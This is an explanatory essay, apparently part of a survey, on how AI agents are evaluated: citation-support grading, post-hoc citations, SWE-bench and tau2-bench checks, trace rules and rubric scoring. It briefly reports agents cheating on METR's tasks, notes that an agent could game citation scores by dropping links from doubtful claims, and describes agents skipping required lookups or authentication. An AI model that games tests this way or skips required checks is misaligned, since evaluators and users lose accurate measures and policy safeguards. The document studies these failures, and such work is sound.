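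The cited sources supported the claims for 78 to 90 per cent of citations from the four deep research agents tested, and for 39 to 94 per cent across all 16 systems. A report with very few citations can still score highly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 94 per cent, but averaged fewer than ten supported citations per task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 81 per cent and averaged 111.

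Both methods fetch the cited page and ask a model whether it supports the claim, yet one gave scores of 39 to 77 per cent and the other 78 to 90 per cent. The two studies tested different models, which may explain part of the gap. Du and colleagues collected their reports in April and May 2025. The amount of searching may also matter. Du and colleagues limited the ordinary language models with search to five rounds where the software allowed it, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored around 80 per cent when limited to two tool calls. But the deep research agents that Du and colleagues tested, which are built to search at length, still scored 78 per cent or more, so less searching probably does not explain the whole gap.

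Claim extraction is a more likely cause. FACT's judge extracts statements that the report ties to a source, so it can leave out a paragraph's opening remarks. For the ordinary language models with search, the researchers also moved each citation marker to the end of its sentence before grading. The parser in *Cited but Not Verified* cannot distinguish opening remarks from sourced facts, so it sends both to the judge.

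The two studies also seem to average their results differently. FACT calculates the share of supported citations in each report and then averages the reports, counting a report without citations as zero. *Cited but Not Verified* appears to pool the claims from all reports. Suppose an agent writes one report in which all 10 claims are supported and another in which 45 of 90 are. Averaging the two reports gives a score of 75 per cent, while pooling their claims gives 55 per cent. If agents have a higher error rate in reports with many citations, pooling will give the lower score.

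Errors by FACT's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably explain little of the gap. On 100 pairs labelled by people, it agreed with 96 per cent of the "support" labels and 92 per cent of the "not support" labels. If half of an agent's claims were supported, a judge with these error rates would mark 52 per cent of them as supported, far below 78 per cent. But 100 pairs is a small sample, and the judge in the other study may have required stronger evidence.

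Neither paper has the data to show how much each of these causes contributes to the gap. Running both methods on the same reports would show how much of the gap comes from the grading. Until that is done, the lower figures from 2026 are not evidence that agents have become worse at citing sources.

Both methods grade only claims that have a citation, so an agent could raise its score by removing the links from its most doubtful claims.

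### Citations added after the fact

A source can support a claim that the model didn't get from it. A model may already have the answer from its training data, write it and then look for a page that supports it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

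Readers cannot tell from the finished text whether the last condition is met. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so, the answer looks the same whether the model took it from the page or already knew it. The researchers therefore changed the documents and examined how this affected the citations.

The researchers used Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer questions from supplied documents. It answered real search queries using five Wikipedia passages at a time. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin" in answer to a question about the biggest penguin. They added the phrase to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone gives no evidence about which penguin is the biggest, so a model that cites the altered passage may only be matching words.

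The model cited the altered passage in 12 per cent of cases (116 of 936) when the passage was chosen at random. The rate was 57 per cent for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for passages it had cited for something else.

The abstract's claim that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness goes further than the experiment supports. The 57 per cent is how often the model cited a passage that the researchers had tampered with. The share of ordinary citations that the model adds after it has reached its answer could be much lower or higher. The random passages give the clearest evidence of word matching, because a relevant passage might already discuss the size of penguins, and adding the name of a species could make it look like real evidence. The researchers also acknowledge that the test assumes the extra text does not change how the model reaches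 its answer.

Wallat and colleagues describe, but did not run, another test that comes closer to the causal question. If a model relies on a document, changing the relevant information in that document should change the model's statement or make the model use other evidence. For the heat-pump agent, an evaluator could change "31 per cent" to "27 per cent" throughout the stored article and rerun the agent from the point where it opened the page. If the agent still writes 31 per cent and cites the article, the figure came from somewhere else. The evaluator would need to run both versions several times, because an agent's output can vary between identical runs.

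The trace can sometimes settle the question with less work. If the agent wrote "31 per cent" in its notes before any tool had returned that figure, it did not get the figure from the article, and a program can check the order of these events. Finding that the agent wrote the figure after a tool returned it proves much less, because an agent can open a page and still write what it already believed.

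An agent that starts with a claim and then looks for a source may leave out evidence against the claim. If it looks for a page to confirm 31 per cent, it can stop when it finds that number, one paragraph before the article gives 19 per cent for all homes. Each citation may pass a support check even though the report presents only evidence that agrees with the claims the agent started with. The order may not matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the article supports the claim.

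### A supported claim can be false

Suppose a heat-pump manufacturer claims on its website that its product cuts heating energy use by 60 per cent, and an agent repeats the claim with a link to the page. The page fully supports the claim, but the claim is still false if independent trials find savings of about 20 per cent. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality out of their test and recommend measuring it separately.

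Age can have the same effect. A government page from 2023 might support the claim that homeowners can get a grant of £5,000, even though the government has since raised the grant to £7,500. Code can compare publication dates or look up an article in a database of retractions, but a page's date doesn't reliably show whether the page is correct, because a statute from 1990 may still be in force and a news story from this morning may repeat an old figure.

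Lists of trusted websites have a similar weakness, because a source can be reliable for one claim and unreliable for another. A manufacturer's page is probably the best source for the price of its heat pump but a poor one for how the pump compares with competing products. Counting sources does not solve the problem either, because five news articles that repeat the same press release provide little more evidence than the release itself.

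Huang and colleagues therefore check claims against the wider literature. A sentence passes if at least one source supports every factual part of it and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part. They label it "contradictory" if a reliable source contradicts the claim and nothing equally strong supports it, and "inconclusive" if evidence is missing or sources conflict without a clear resolution. The manufacturer's claim would fail this check even though the manufacturer's own page supports it.

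The stricter definition makes grading much harder because the grader has to find the relevant studies, decide which are more credible and work out whether they really conflict. Grading a single claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims.

### How well specialists check claims

Huang and colleagues tested whether specialists could do this reliably. They recruited PhD students who had each published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the field they would check. Each student wrote six research questions, received reports on them from deep research agents and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring important claims and those most likely to be wrong.

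The researchers hid some claims whose answers they already knew among the others. Most were sentences from the reports that the researchers had changed to introduce an error, such as reversing a cause and its effect, crediting a finding to the wrong paper or dropping a qualifier. The rest were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against the cited sources. The specialists knew that the task contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to be paid in full, but they did not know which claims were tests.

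Working without help, the specialists gave the right verdict on 87 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, or 60.8 per cent. Of these claims, 120 had planted errors and 23 did not, so labelling every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84 per cent. The specialists missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors (28 to 47 per cent), depending on how many of their 56 mistakes were on sound claims.

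The specialists were checking claims against a whole literature, so the result does not mean that they misread a cited page 40 per cent of the time. The sample was also small, since the test set has 15 reports and each specialist checked three, which implies only five specialists. But the hidden claims seem sound, because the specialists confirmed 99.3 per cent of the answers after the researchers revealed them. The result is a strong reason not to treat one specialist's verdict on a difficult claim as a reference label.

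### Labels that can change

The researchers then had the specialists review their labels with help from AI agents. An agent checked each claim independently, and if it disagreed with the current label, it had to submit its verdict with evidence and reasons. The specialist compared this with the case for the current label and changed the label only if the agent's case was stronger. The researchers told the specialists that the agents made mistakes and that their own earlier labels contained some too. Over three rounds with increasingly capable agents, the labels' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 per cent to 80.4, 85.3 and then 90.9 per cent.

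The specialists did not simply defer to the agents. In the paper's breakdown of the hidden claims, whose totals match the first round, the specialists kept the right label on 19 of the 23 claims that they had right and the agent had wrong. They corrected 32 of the 40 claims that they had wrong and the agent had right.

The experiment had no comparison group that reviewed its labels without an agent, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at the claims again. The specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent got wrong, which is some evidence against this explanation. These errors also show the limit of the method, because a mistake that the specialist and the agent share produces no disagreement to review.

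The resulting benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, keeps the reasons for every label and lets later systems challenge them in the same way. This takes less of the specialists' time than starting again. The first round of labelling took about two-thirds of their time, and the number of claims that needed their attention fell from 621 in that round to 182 in the last. The researchers plan to have AI agents review most future challenges, with periodic checks by specialists.

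Because the labels can be revised, a grader's score applies only to one version of the benchmark. A model judge that disagrees with a wrong label loses a point until someone corrects the label, so its score can rise even though the judge has not changed. The labels can also drift towards the verdicts of the systems that challenge them. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checking agent, supplied the challenges in the last two rounds and then scored highest of the systems compared on the finished benchmark. Some of its advantage may come from labels that it helped to change. To limit this drift, the researchers plan a new specialist review whenever more than 5 per cent of the labels have changed since the last one.

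## Whether the task was done and the rules were kept

An agent that cancels a booking or repairs a program changes something outside the conversation, and code can check that change directly. Evaluators compare the final state of the environment with a stored correct state, run tests on code the agent wrote, or apply rules to the trace. For each of these checks, a person must first decide what counts as correct.

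### Comparing the final state with a stored one

Each task in tau2-bench starts from a fixed database. The task's author works out and stores what the database should contain after an agent handles the request correctly. After the run, a program compares the agent's database with the stored one. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating such tasks, describes success in these benchmarks as moving from an initial state to a target state.

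The run in the airline case fails because the agent's database shows the reservation as cancelled, while the stored database still contains it, as the policy requires. Nothing during the run would have revealed the mistake. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls this a silent policy violation and attributes it to the tool's design. A cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists, but not the fare class, the insurance or whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. A tool that enforced the policy would return an error and leave the reservation unchanged.

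The task's author has to interpret the policy for each customer and decide whether more than one final state is acceptable. Suppose a customer asks for the cheapest flight on Friday and two flights cost the same. If the stored database contains the morning flight, an agent that books the afternoon one will fail. The author also has to choose which fields to compare, or a correct run could fail because a note is worded differently. Authors do make mistakes when writing tasks. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) used tau2-verified, a corrected edition of the benchmark whose makers had fixed annotation and database errors by hand.

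### Running tests on the agent's code

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this type, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a reported issue with the code change that resolved it. The agent sees the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. When the agent finishes, a program runs two sets of tests on its version of the code. The tests in the first set failed before the original fix and passed afterwards, so they check whether the agent resolved the issue. Those in the second set passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the agent broke something else. The agent's code has to pass every test in both sets for the problem to count as solved.

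The tests came with the original fix and were written to check that particular solution. The benchmark's builders then used the same tests to judge every other solution. Tests also cover only the cases that someone thought of. If all the tests of a sorting function use lists with at least two items, a function that crashes on an empty list will still pass.

### Rules over the trace

Some rules concern actions that don't show in the final state. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a program that blocks five kinds of rule-breaking tool calls before they run. A call may not fit the tool's interface, for example because a field is missing. It may conflict with the current state, like cancelling a flight that has already departed. It may come too early, before the agent has authenticated the customer. The agent may lack authorization to make it, or the policy may prohibit it outright. An evaluator who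 has the tool's schema, the relevant data, the required order of calls and a list of permissions can apply the same rules to a finished trace.

The number of violations depends partly on how strict people choose to make the rules. On tau2-bench, LEANGUARD stopped 411 calls for coming too early, 164 of them only because of two stricter rules. Without those rules, the same agents would have had 40 per cent fewer violations of this kind.

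Not every rule about a trace is one that code can check. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then evaluates traces against them. Most of its evaluators are model judges, but the researchers recommend separating rules that a machine can check from those that need a judgement about meaning. For a tau2-bench airline agent, the division might look like this:

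| Rule | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| A cancellation call must include a reservation number | Code, using the tool's schema |
| The payment method must exist in the customer's profile | Code, using the profile |
| The agent must not write to the customer and call a tool in the same message | Code, using the message log |
| The agent must call the transfer tool before sending a fixed notice of the transfer | Code, using the order of events and the exact wording |
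| The customer must confirm before the agent changes a booking | Code for the order, a model or person for whether the reply was a confirmation |
| The agent must not give subjective recommendations | A model or person |

Code can settle only structural rules, those about the names, arguments and order of events. AgentPex stores a forbidden sequence as a pair of tools with a reason, so a program could scan the trace for a call to the second tool after a call to the first. Someone must still decide whether the rule covers only consecutive calls or any later call.

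Sharma and colleagues found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 runs (83 per cent) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect tau2-bench score. Of the 723 violations they recorded for this model, 449 were cases of writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which few customers would mind. Another model, o4-mini, never did this, but seven times it changed an account without the required authentication. A plain count would treat both kinds of violation as equal and make o4-mini look much safer.

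The extracted rules can also be wrong. The researchers checked ten, and one was missing the condition for when it applied. A program that enforced such a rule would fail agents for doing what their instructions allowed.

### Correct endings that skipped a check

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. If the customer is telling the truth, an agent that cancels without checking the booking date leaves the database in the same state as one that checks. Rabinovich and colleagues call the unchecked cancellation a near miss, or latent failure.

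They found these cases with ToolGuard, which uses a language model to convert a written policy into code that checks each state-changing call. They ran this code on finished traces. Whenever the code required a fact, such as the booking date, a second program searched the earlier tool results for it. Any lookup that returned the fact counted, but a statement by the customer did not. The program recorded a latent failure if it found no such lookup and the run had still ended in the correct state.

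The researchers ran six models four times on each of 50 airline tasks. Latent failures occurred in 8 to 17 per cent of the runs that contained a state-changing call. Some of those runs ended in the wrong state, so the share among correct runs can be higher. Qwen2.5-72b had a rate of 8 per cent across 144 runs with changes, but only about 78 of all its runs ended correctly. Latent failures therefore occurred in at least 15 per cent of its correct runs that changed the database.

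The result also depends on the program that searches the trace. One author labelled about 400 runs from two agents by hand and found latent failures in 7 per cent of each agent's runs. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the same cases. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex reported 17 and 20 per cent for the two agents because it missed lookups that were in the trace, an error that was found only by comparison with the hand labels.

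*PolicyGuide* (2026) counted individual calls instead of runs. In a standard agent's successful runs, 25 per cent of the state-changing calls in airline, 48 per cent in retail and none in telecom lacked a required lookup. According to the paper, the zero for telecom does not show better conduct, because the check there was an adapted version that could not distinguish between agents.

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) planted faults in ten agent workflows and checked which tests detected them. Tests of task success often missed loosened permissions, because an agent with too much access can still give the right answer. The best of the ordinary test suites scored 0.72 on structural faults and 0.56 on safety faults.

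### A detector with the wrong name

Trace rules can also mislabel an agent's actions. In the calculator experiment, Adeniji and colleagues had a program count any repeated calculation as verification. A human reviewer disagreed with the program on 14 of 81 traces. In 12 of these, the program had counted a check that the reviewer did not recognise, in some cases because the agent was stuck in a loop. The program also missed silent corrections.

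The reviewer found real verification in only 6 of the 81 traces. The detector agreed with the reviewer on 67 traces, with a kappa of 0.29, while a program that always reported "no verification" would have agreed on 75. A better detector might not have solved the problem, because people had not settled what "verified" meant. Two annotators who labelled 40 traces without seeing any other labels also had a kappa of 0.29 with each other.

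Another detector checked whether an agent had used a faulty result. For one model, it initially could not classify 56 of 155 cases. The researchers then extended its rules to recognise more ways of using a number, which reduced the unclassified cases to 6. Both versions ran on the same traces, so the whole change came from the detector.

### What a correct program leaves open

These cases support a general argument about code checks. Its first premise is that a code check objectively determines whether an agent met the specification, meaning the stored state, tests or rules that the check applies. For example, whether a database matches the stored copy is a matter of fact.

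The second premise is that the specification is a human choice. A task's author chose the morning flight, and SWE-bench reuses the original tests by choice. Either choice could have been different without introducing a bug. The choice is still human when a language model writes the rules, as in ToolGuard and AgentPex, because someone has to pick the model, write its instructions and accept the result.

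The third premise is that people want to know something other than whether the work met the specification. They read "passed the tests" as "fixed the bug" and "no violations" as "followed the policy". The verdict is therefore valid for them only as far as the specification matches the property they care about. If the specification is too strict, sound work will fail, and if it is too lenient, faulty work will pass.

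People choose how to specify success, but their choice need not be arbitrary. A reservation marked "cancelled" in the airline's database has clearly been cancelled, so a specification that relies on that record is unlikely to be wrong. Errors are much more likely with labels such as "resolved the issue" or "verified the result", which are easier to dispute.

Defenders of code checks can accept all of this and reply that anyone can read a written specification and correct its faults, and that the evaluator can then regrade every old run. An expert's unwritten impression of good work can't be inspected or corrected in this way. This is a good reply, and the history of SWE-bench shows how well it holds up in practice.

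### Two audits of coding tests

OpenAI first tried to correct SWE-bench in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

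They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and required details of one specific solution. In one of these, from the Python tool pylint, the task was to make a program read type hints. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail immediately. In 26 problems, the tests were too wide and covered work that wasn't in the description. One of these described a single missing result in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three issues. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

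The auditors chose problems that o3, a strong model, often failed, which is where unfair tests are most likely to be, so the figure of 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of all 500, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. The selection also made the audit more likely to find tests that reject a good fix than tests that pass a bad one, because tests that pass a bad fix would mostly be among the problems that o3 appeared to solve every time, which the auditors did not examine.

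Unfair tests can lower every model's score, and they can also favour a model that was trained on the solution over one that can program but was not. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

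OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It says the tasks were often too strict, too vague or misleading because they came from real software projects.

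The audits support part of the defenders' reply. OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests that its models fail, but anyone can check its claim about pylint by opening the test file and seeing the import. Inspection was slow and expensive, though. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each problem and still let these flaws through, and the later reviewers could use a strong model's failures to decide where to look. In the meantime, developers spent about 18 months using the scores to measure progress.

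### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes inspection finds no mistake to correct. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and said that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the attempts. R&D World reports the three results:

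| How METR counts runs with detected cheating | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Each rule fits in one line, and none contains a bug. Counting the runs as failures makes sense for someone who wants to know how often the model completes a task as intended, but it understates the model's ability if the model could have completed some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it may not be able to do.

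Leaving the runs out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon. This helps explain the very wide confidence interval. Leaving them out also means assuming that the model would have done about as well on the discarded tasks as on others of similar length. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

The defenders' reply helps only partly, because publishing the rules lets readers see why the numbers differ but not which number to use. That depends on what they want to measure. If they want to measure the model's honest ability, the existing runs may not contain the evidence they need. METR could get more of it by repeating the affected tasks in an environment that makes the cheating impossible.

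### The software around the model

Even when a test grades every piece of code correctly, its scores can mislead people about the model that wrote the code, because they also depend on the software that runs the agent. This software, often called a scaffold or harness, controls which tools the model has and what it sees after each step. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that changing only this software moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. A five-point lead on this benchmark could therefore come from the model or from its software.

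An agent's score also depends on how the evaluation connects to the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a gap of 23 points on tau-bench between its own interface and standard ones. In a chemistry task run by Adeniji and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b scored 52 per cent with no planted faults. In many of the failed runs, the server had returned the model's tool calls as plain text, so the tools never ran. The model scored 97 per cent on the runs that the server handled properly.

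### Verdicts that allow "unknown"

When a server breaks a run, there is no evidence that the model would have failed, but a check with only two verdicts has to put the run somewhere. Gao (2026), in *AGENTEVAL*, describes a system with a third verdict. Before the run, the evaluator lists the agent's obligations, such as refunding the right amount, once, on the authorized order. The verdict is then:

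- pass, if the evidence establishes that the agent met every obligation;
- fail, if the evidence establishes that the agent broke at least one;
- unknown, if it establishes neither.

A single proven violation fails the agent, even if other evidence is missing. Suppose the airline's policy requires both an eligible booking and the customer's confirmation, and part of the conversation log is missing. If the booking was ineligible, the agent fails whatever the customer said, but if it was eligible, the verdict is unknown because the confirmation may have been in the missing part. Gao keeps interrupted runs separate from unknown ones, and labels a record invalid if it belongs to a different task or version from the one being assessed.

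Of 32 test runs, 30 finished. The system graded 23 of these as passes, 2 as fails and 5 as unknown, while a simpler check of only the final goal gave 23 passes and 7 fails. The five runs graded differently came from tasks in which the agent needed an answer from the requester and, by design, did not get one. The agents had not produced the expected document, but whether they should have depended on the missing answer.

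The success rate is 77 per cent if the unknowns are counted as failures and 93 per cent if they are counted as passes. Gao cautions that the true rate is sure to lie between these figures only if each unresolved run has a correct verdict that the evidence did not reveal. In these five runs, it was not settled what the agent was obliged to do.

Sometimes the evaluator can resolve an unknown verdict with information that the agent never had. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look acceptable but break a policy because of hidden facts. For example, an agent might send a customer a file that the company has marked as confidential in a register that the agent cannot see. An evaluator with only the trace should return a verdict of unknown, but one that also has the register would find a violation. The evaluator must decide separately whether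 to hold the violation against the agent, since the agent could not have known.

A third verdict helps when evidence is missing, but not when the task specification omits a rule. Gao checked the 30 finished runs with a separately written program, and its verdicts matched the system's every time. That is good evidence that the system applies its specification correctly. But both programs used the same task specifications, so if those left out a rule against, say, telling one customer about another's refund, both would pass an agent that did so.

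## What a rubric fixes and what it leaves to judgement

A code check needs a specification precise enough for a program to apply. A rubric is a specification in ordinary language, so it can also cover qualities that a program can't measure, such as how well a report explains its evidence. It replaces the question "is this a good report?" with a list of narrower questions.

### From criteria to a score

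Here is an invented rubric for a version of the heat-pump report, with one grader's verdicts.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States how much heating energy use fell in the trial | 5 | Met |
| Says that the figure covers only homes that completed the trial | 4 | Not met |
| Compares heat pumps with another way of saving energy | 2 | Met |
| Claims that heat pumps stop working below freezing | −4 | Met |

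The last criterion is negative because it describes an error, so "met" means that the report contains the error. The usual score is:

score = (sum of the weights of the met criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

The weights of the met criteria add up to 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 and the positive weights add up to 11, so the report scores 3/11, or 0.27. Without the error it would score 7/11, or 0.64. A report that meets every positive criterion and makes none of the listed errors scores 1. Scores can fall below zero, since a report that meets no positive criterion and makes only this error scores −4/11.

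Under this formula, a report can make up for an error by meeting enough other criteria. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research, uses a stricter rule. For example, it requires a report on an oil producer to compare the company with named competitors. Several yes/no criteria check parts of that comparison, and a negative criterion describes a tempting substitute, comparison with the industry average. A report that offers the substitute gets zero for the whole requirement.

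A program can do this arithmetic, but someone still has to choose the criteria, word them, weight them and decide whether the report meets each one.

### Weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose report A meets the first two of three criteria and report B meets only the third. With weights of 3, 3 and 5, A scores 6/11 (0.55) and B scores 5/11 (0.45). Another expert, who thinks the first two criteria matter slightly less, chooses weights of 2, 2 and 5. B now ranks first, with 5/9 (0.56) to A's 4/9 (0.44), even though the reports and the verdicts on each criterion are the same.

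The weights affect which of two reports scores higher only when each does better than the other on at least one criterion. This is common when the reports are long and the rubric has dozens of criteria. If report A meets every positive criterion that report B meets and at least one more, and makes none of the listed errors, A will score higher under any weights.

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) used a Korean writing rubric to compare essays by students and by four language models. One alternative weighting of the rubric reversed the order of two models, Solar and Llama 3.1, but all four stayed ahead of the students under every weighting tried. There were only six essays from each source, so the two models may have been too close to rank under any weighting.

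Giving every criterion the same weight is also a choice. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), one answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher.

### What settles each criterion

Criteria that look alike on the page can need very different evidence.

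| Criterion | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Contains a table | Code |
| States the 2024 figure as 31 per cent | A reference answer |
| Explains the trade-off between cost and savings clearly | Judgement |
| Uses the most up-to-date information | Nothing, unless the rubric fixes a date |

A program can find a table by parsing the report, but it would also pass a table whose contents are meaningless. For the second criterion, someone who knows the right figure has to write it down, and then a grader only needs to compare. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested how much the rest of a rubric adds when there is an official answer. Six model judges were as consistent when given only the official answer as when given the full rubric (0.888 against 0.880, where 1 is perfect).

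Judges have more trouble with the third kind. *Autorubric* (2026) examined 2,793 verdicts on reports from three deep research systems. Judges disagreed on 28 per cent of verdicts where the criterion required critical analysis, such as an assessment of strengths and limitations, but on only about 15 per cent where it required a list. They also disagreed on 11 of the 30 verdicts about quantitative thresholds, so including a number in a criterion did not guarantee agreement.

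The fourth criterion comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). Peng, Qi and colleagues removed about 6 per cent of the criteria they had collected from other benchmarks because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. A model judge will still answer "met" or "not met" when asked about such a criterion, and the score will not show that the criterion could not be decided. "Uses the latest figures published by 1 October 2026" is decidable, though a grader may have to search for newer figures.

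### ResearchRubrics and partial credit

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the data-labelling company Scale AI, is one of the largest sets of hand-written criteria for research agents. It contains 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria, about 26 per request, and took more than 2,800 hours of work. One expert drafted each request and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made a final independent check. Language models wrote none of the criteria. The experts had a strong background in science or engineering and chose topics they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists in them.

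Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something that a minimally acceptable answer must contain, and −4 or −5 marks an error that makes the answer harmful or invalid. Criteria with these weights are mandatory, and the rest are optional. The overall score combines both kinds, so a score of 0.6 can mean that a report lacks something essential or that it only falls short on optional criteria. Readers need separate results for mandatory and optional criteria to tell which.

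The researchers graded three agents in two ways. In the first, a judge could mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied (worth half the weight) or not satisfied. In the second, "partially satisfied" counted as not satisfied. Nine human annotators also graded the 303 reports, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of three model judges.

| Agent | Score with partial credit | Score without | Judge–human agreement with partial credit | Judge–human agreement without |
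|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7 | 61.5 | 0.53–0.57 | 0.73–0.76 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4 | 59.7 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6 | 48.7 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.72–0.72 |

The agreement figures are macro F1 scores. For each possible verdict, F1 combines precision (how often the humans agreed when the judge gave that verdict) and recall (how often the judge agreed when the humans gave it). Macro F1 is the average of these scores across the verdicts, and 1 means perfect agreement.

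Partial credit raised every agent's score by 6 to 8 points and left their order the same, but it lowered agreement between the human and the judge by 16 to 22 points. Part of that drop comes from how agreement is measured. If all verdicts were equally common, a judge that guessed at random would score 0.5 with two options and 0.33 with three. Merging two verdicts also removes any disagreement between them. If we rescale the averages so that guessing scores 0, agreement still falls from about 0.46 to 0.32, so graders do seem to disagree about what counts as "partially". A rubric of yes/no criteria avoids this problem and still gives the report as a whole partial credit, because it can meet some criteria and miss others.

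### Small changes in wording

Many criteria in ResearchRubrics include examples of what would satisfy them. When the researchers removed the examples, agreement between model judges and humans fell by 1 to 3 points. When they had a language model expand each criterion to about 100 words, agreement fell by 19 to 22 points. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues conclude that automatic expansion distorts criteria. But they had told the model to add missing information, so the longer criteria probably required more than the originals. If the humans graded against the original wording, as seems likely, they and the judges were applying different criteria.

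Clearer wording can also make judges more consistent without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote disputed parts of rubrics without adding new requirements. The model judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not detectably change on any of three datasets. In one preliminary check, a criterion required that a medical answer not ask the user follow-up questions, yet two judges passed a response that consisted entirely of them.

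### When different people write the rubric

*PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for finance and law, reports 93.9 per cent agreement between experts that its rubrics are valid. This figure measures agreement about criteria that were already written, and an expert who approves all of a colleague's criteria could still have written different ones.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, graded an agent that turns the audio of a medical appointment into a note in the patient's record. Two clinicians wrote separate rubrics for each of 823 cases. Each clinician compared several notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria. The researchers accepted a rubric only if a model judge always put the clinician's best note above the worst when it scored both notes three times. The judge then used each rubric to rank ten notes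 per case for each of seven versions of the agent.

The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median tau between the two clinicians' rubrics was 0.47 to 0.57 for the first four versions of the agent and 0.38 to 0.43 for the last three. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means a quarter of the pairs of notes are in a different order in the two rankings. The judge added little variation, since the median difference between repeated scores with the same clinician's rubric was zero.

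The rubrics disagreed this much even though all of them had to include a criterion on completeness and another on not repeating what was already in the chart, and the median rubric had only five criteria. Each rubric matched its author's own choice of best and worst note, so much of the disagreement may reflect what the clinicians valued, though some may be noise between notes of nearly equal quality. At least a quarter of the scores for the last three versions were 100 per cent, which left fewer differences to rank and, according to the researchers, helps explain why tau fell. Canvas Medical, which makes the agent, funded the study.

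Wang and colleagues measured how the choice of expert affects a ranking of agents. They used language models to extract the questions that analysts had addressed in 3,079 Chinese financial research reports and grouped them by type of research. A typical report covered only 54 per cent of the questions for its type. The researchers then graded ten agents on all the questions and again on only those in one expert's report for each task. Using one expert's questions raised scores by 10.5 points and reversed the order of about nine of the 45 pairs of agents (tau = 0.60). Changing the model judge reversed about three pairs (tau = 0.87).

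An analyst may leave out a question because it does not apply to the company, so not every gap is an oversight. But the experiment may understate how much analysts differ, because it only removed questions from a shared rubric. Analysts who started from scratch would also have worded and weighted their criteria differently.

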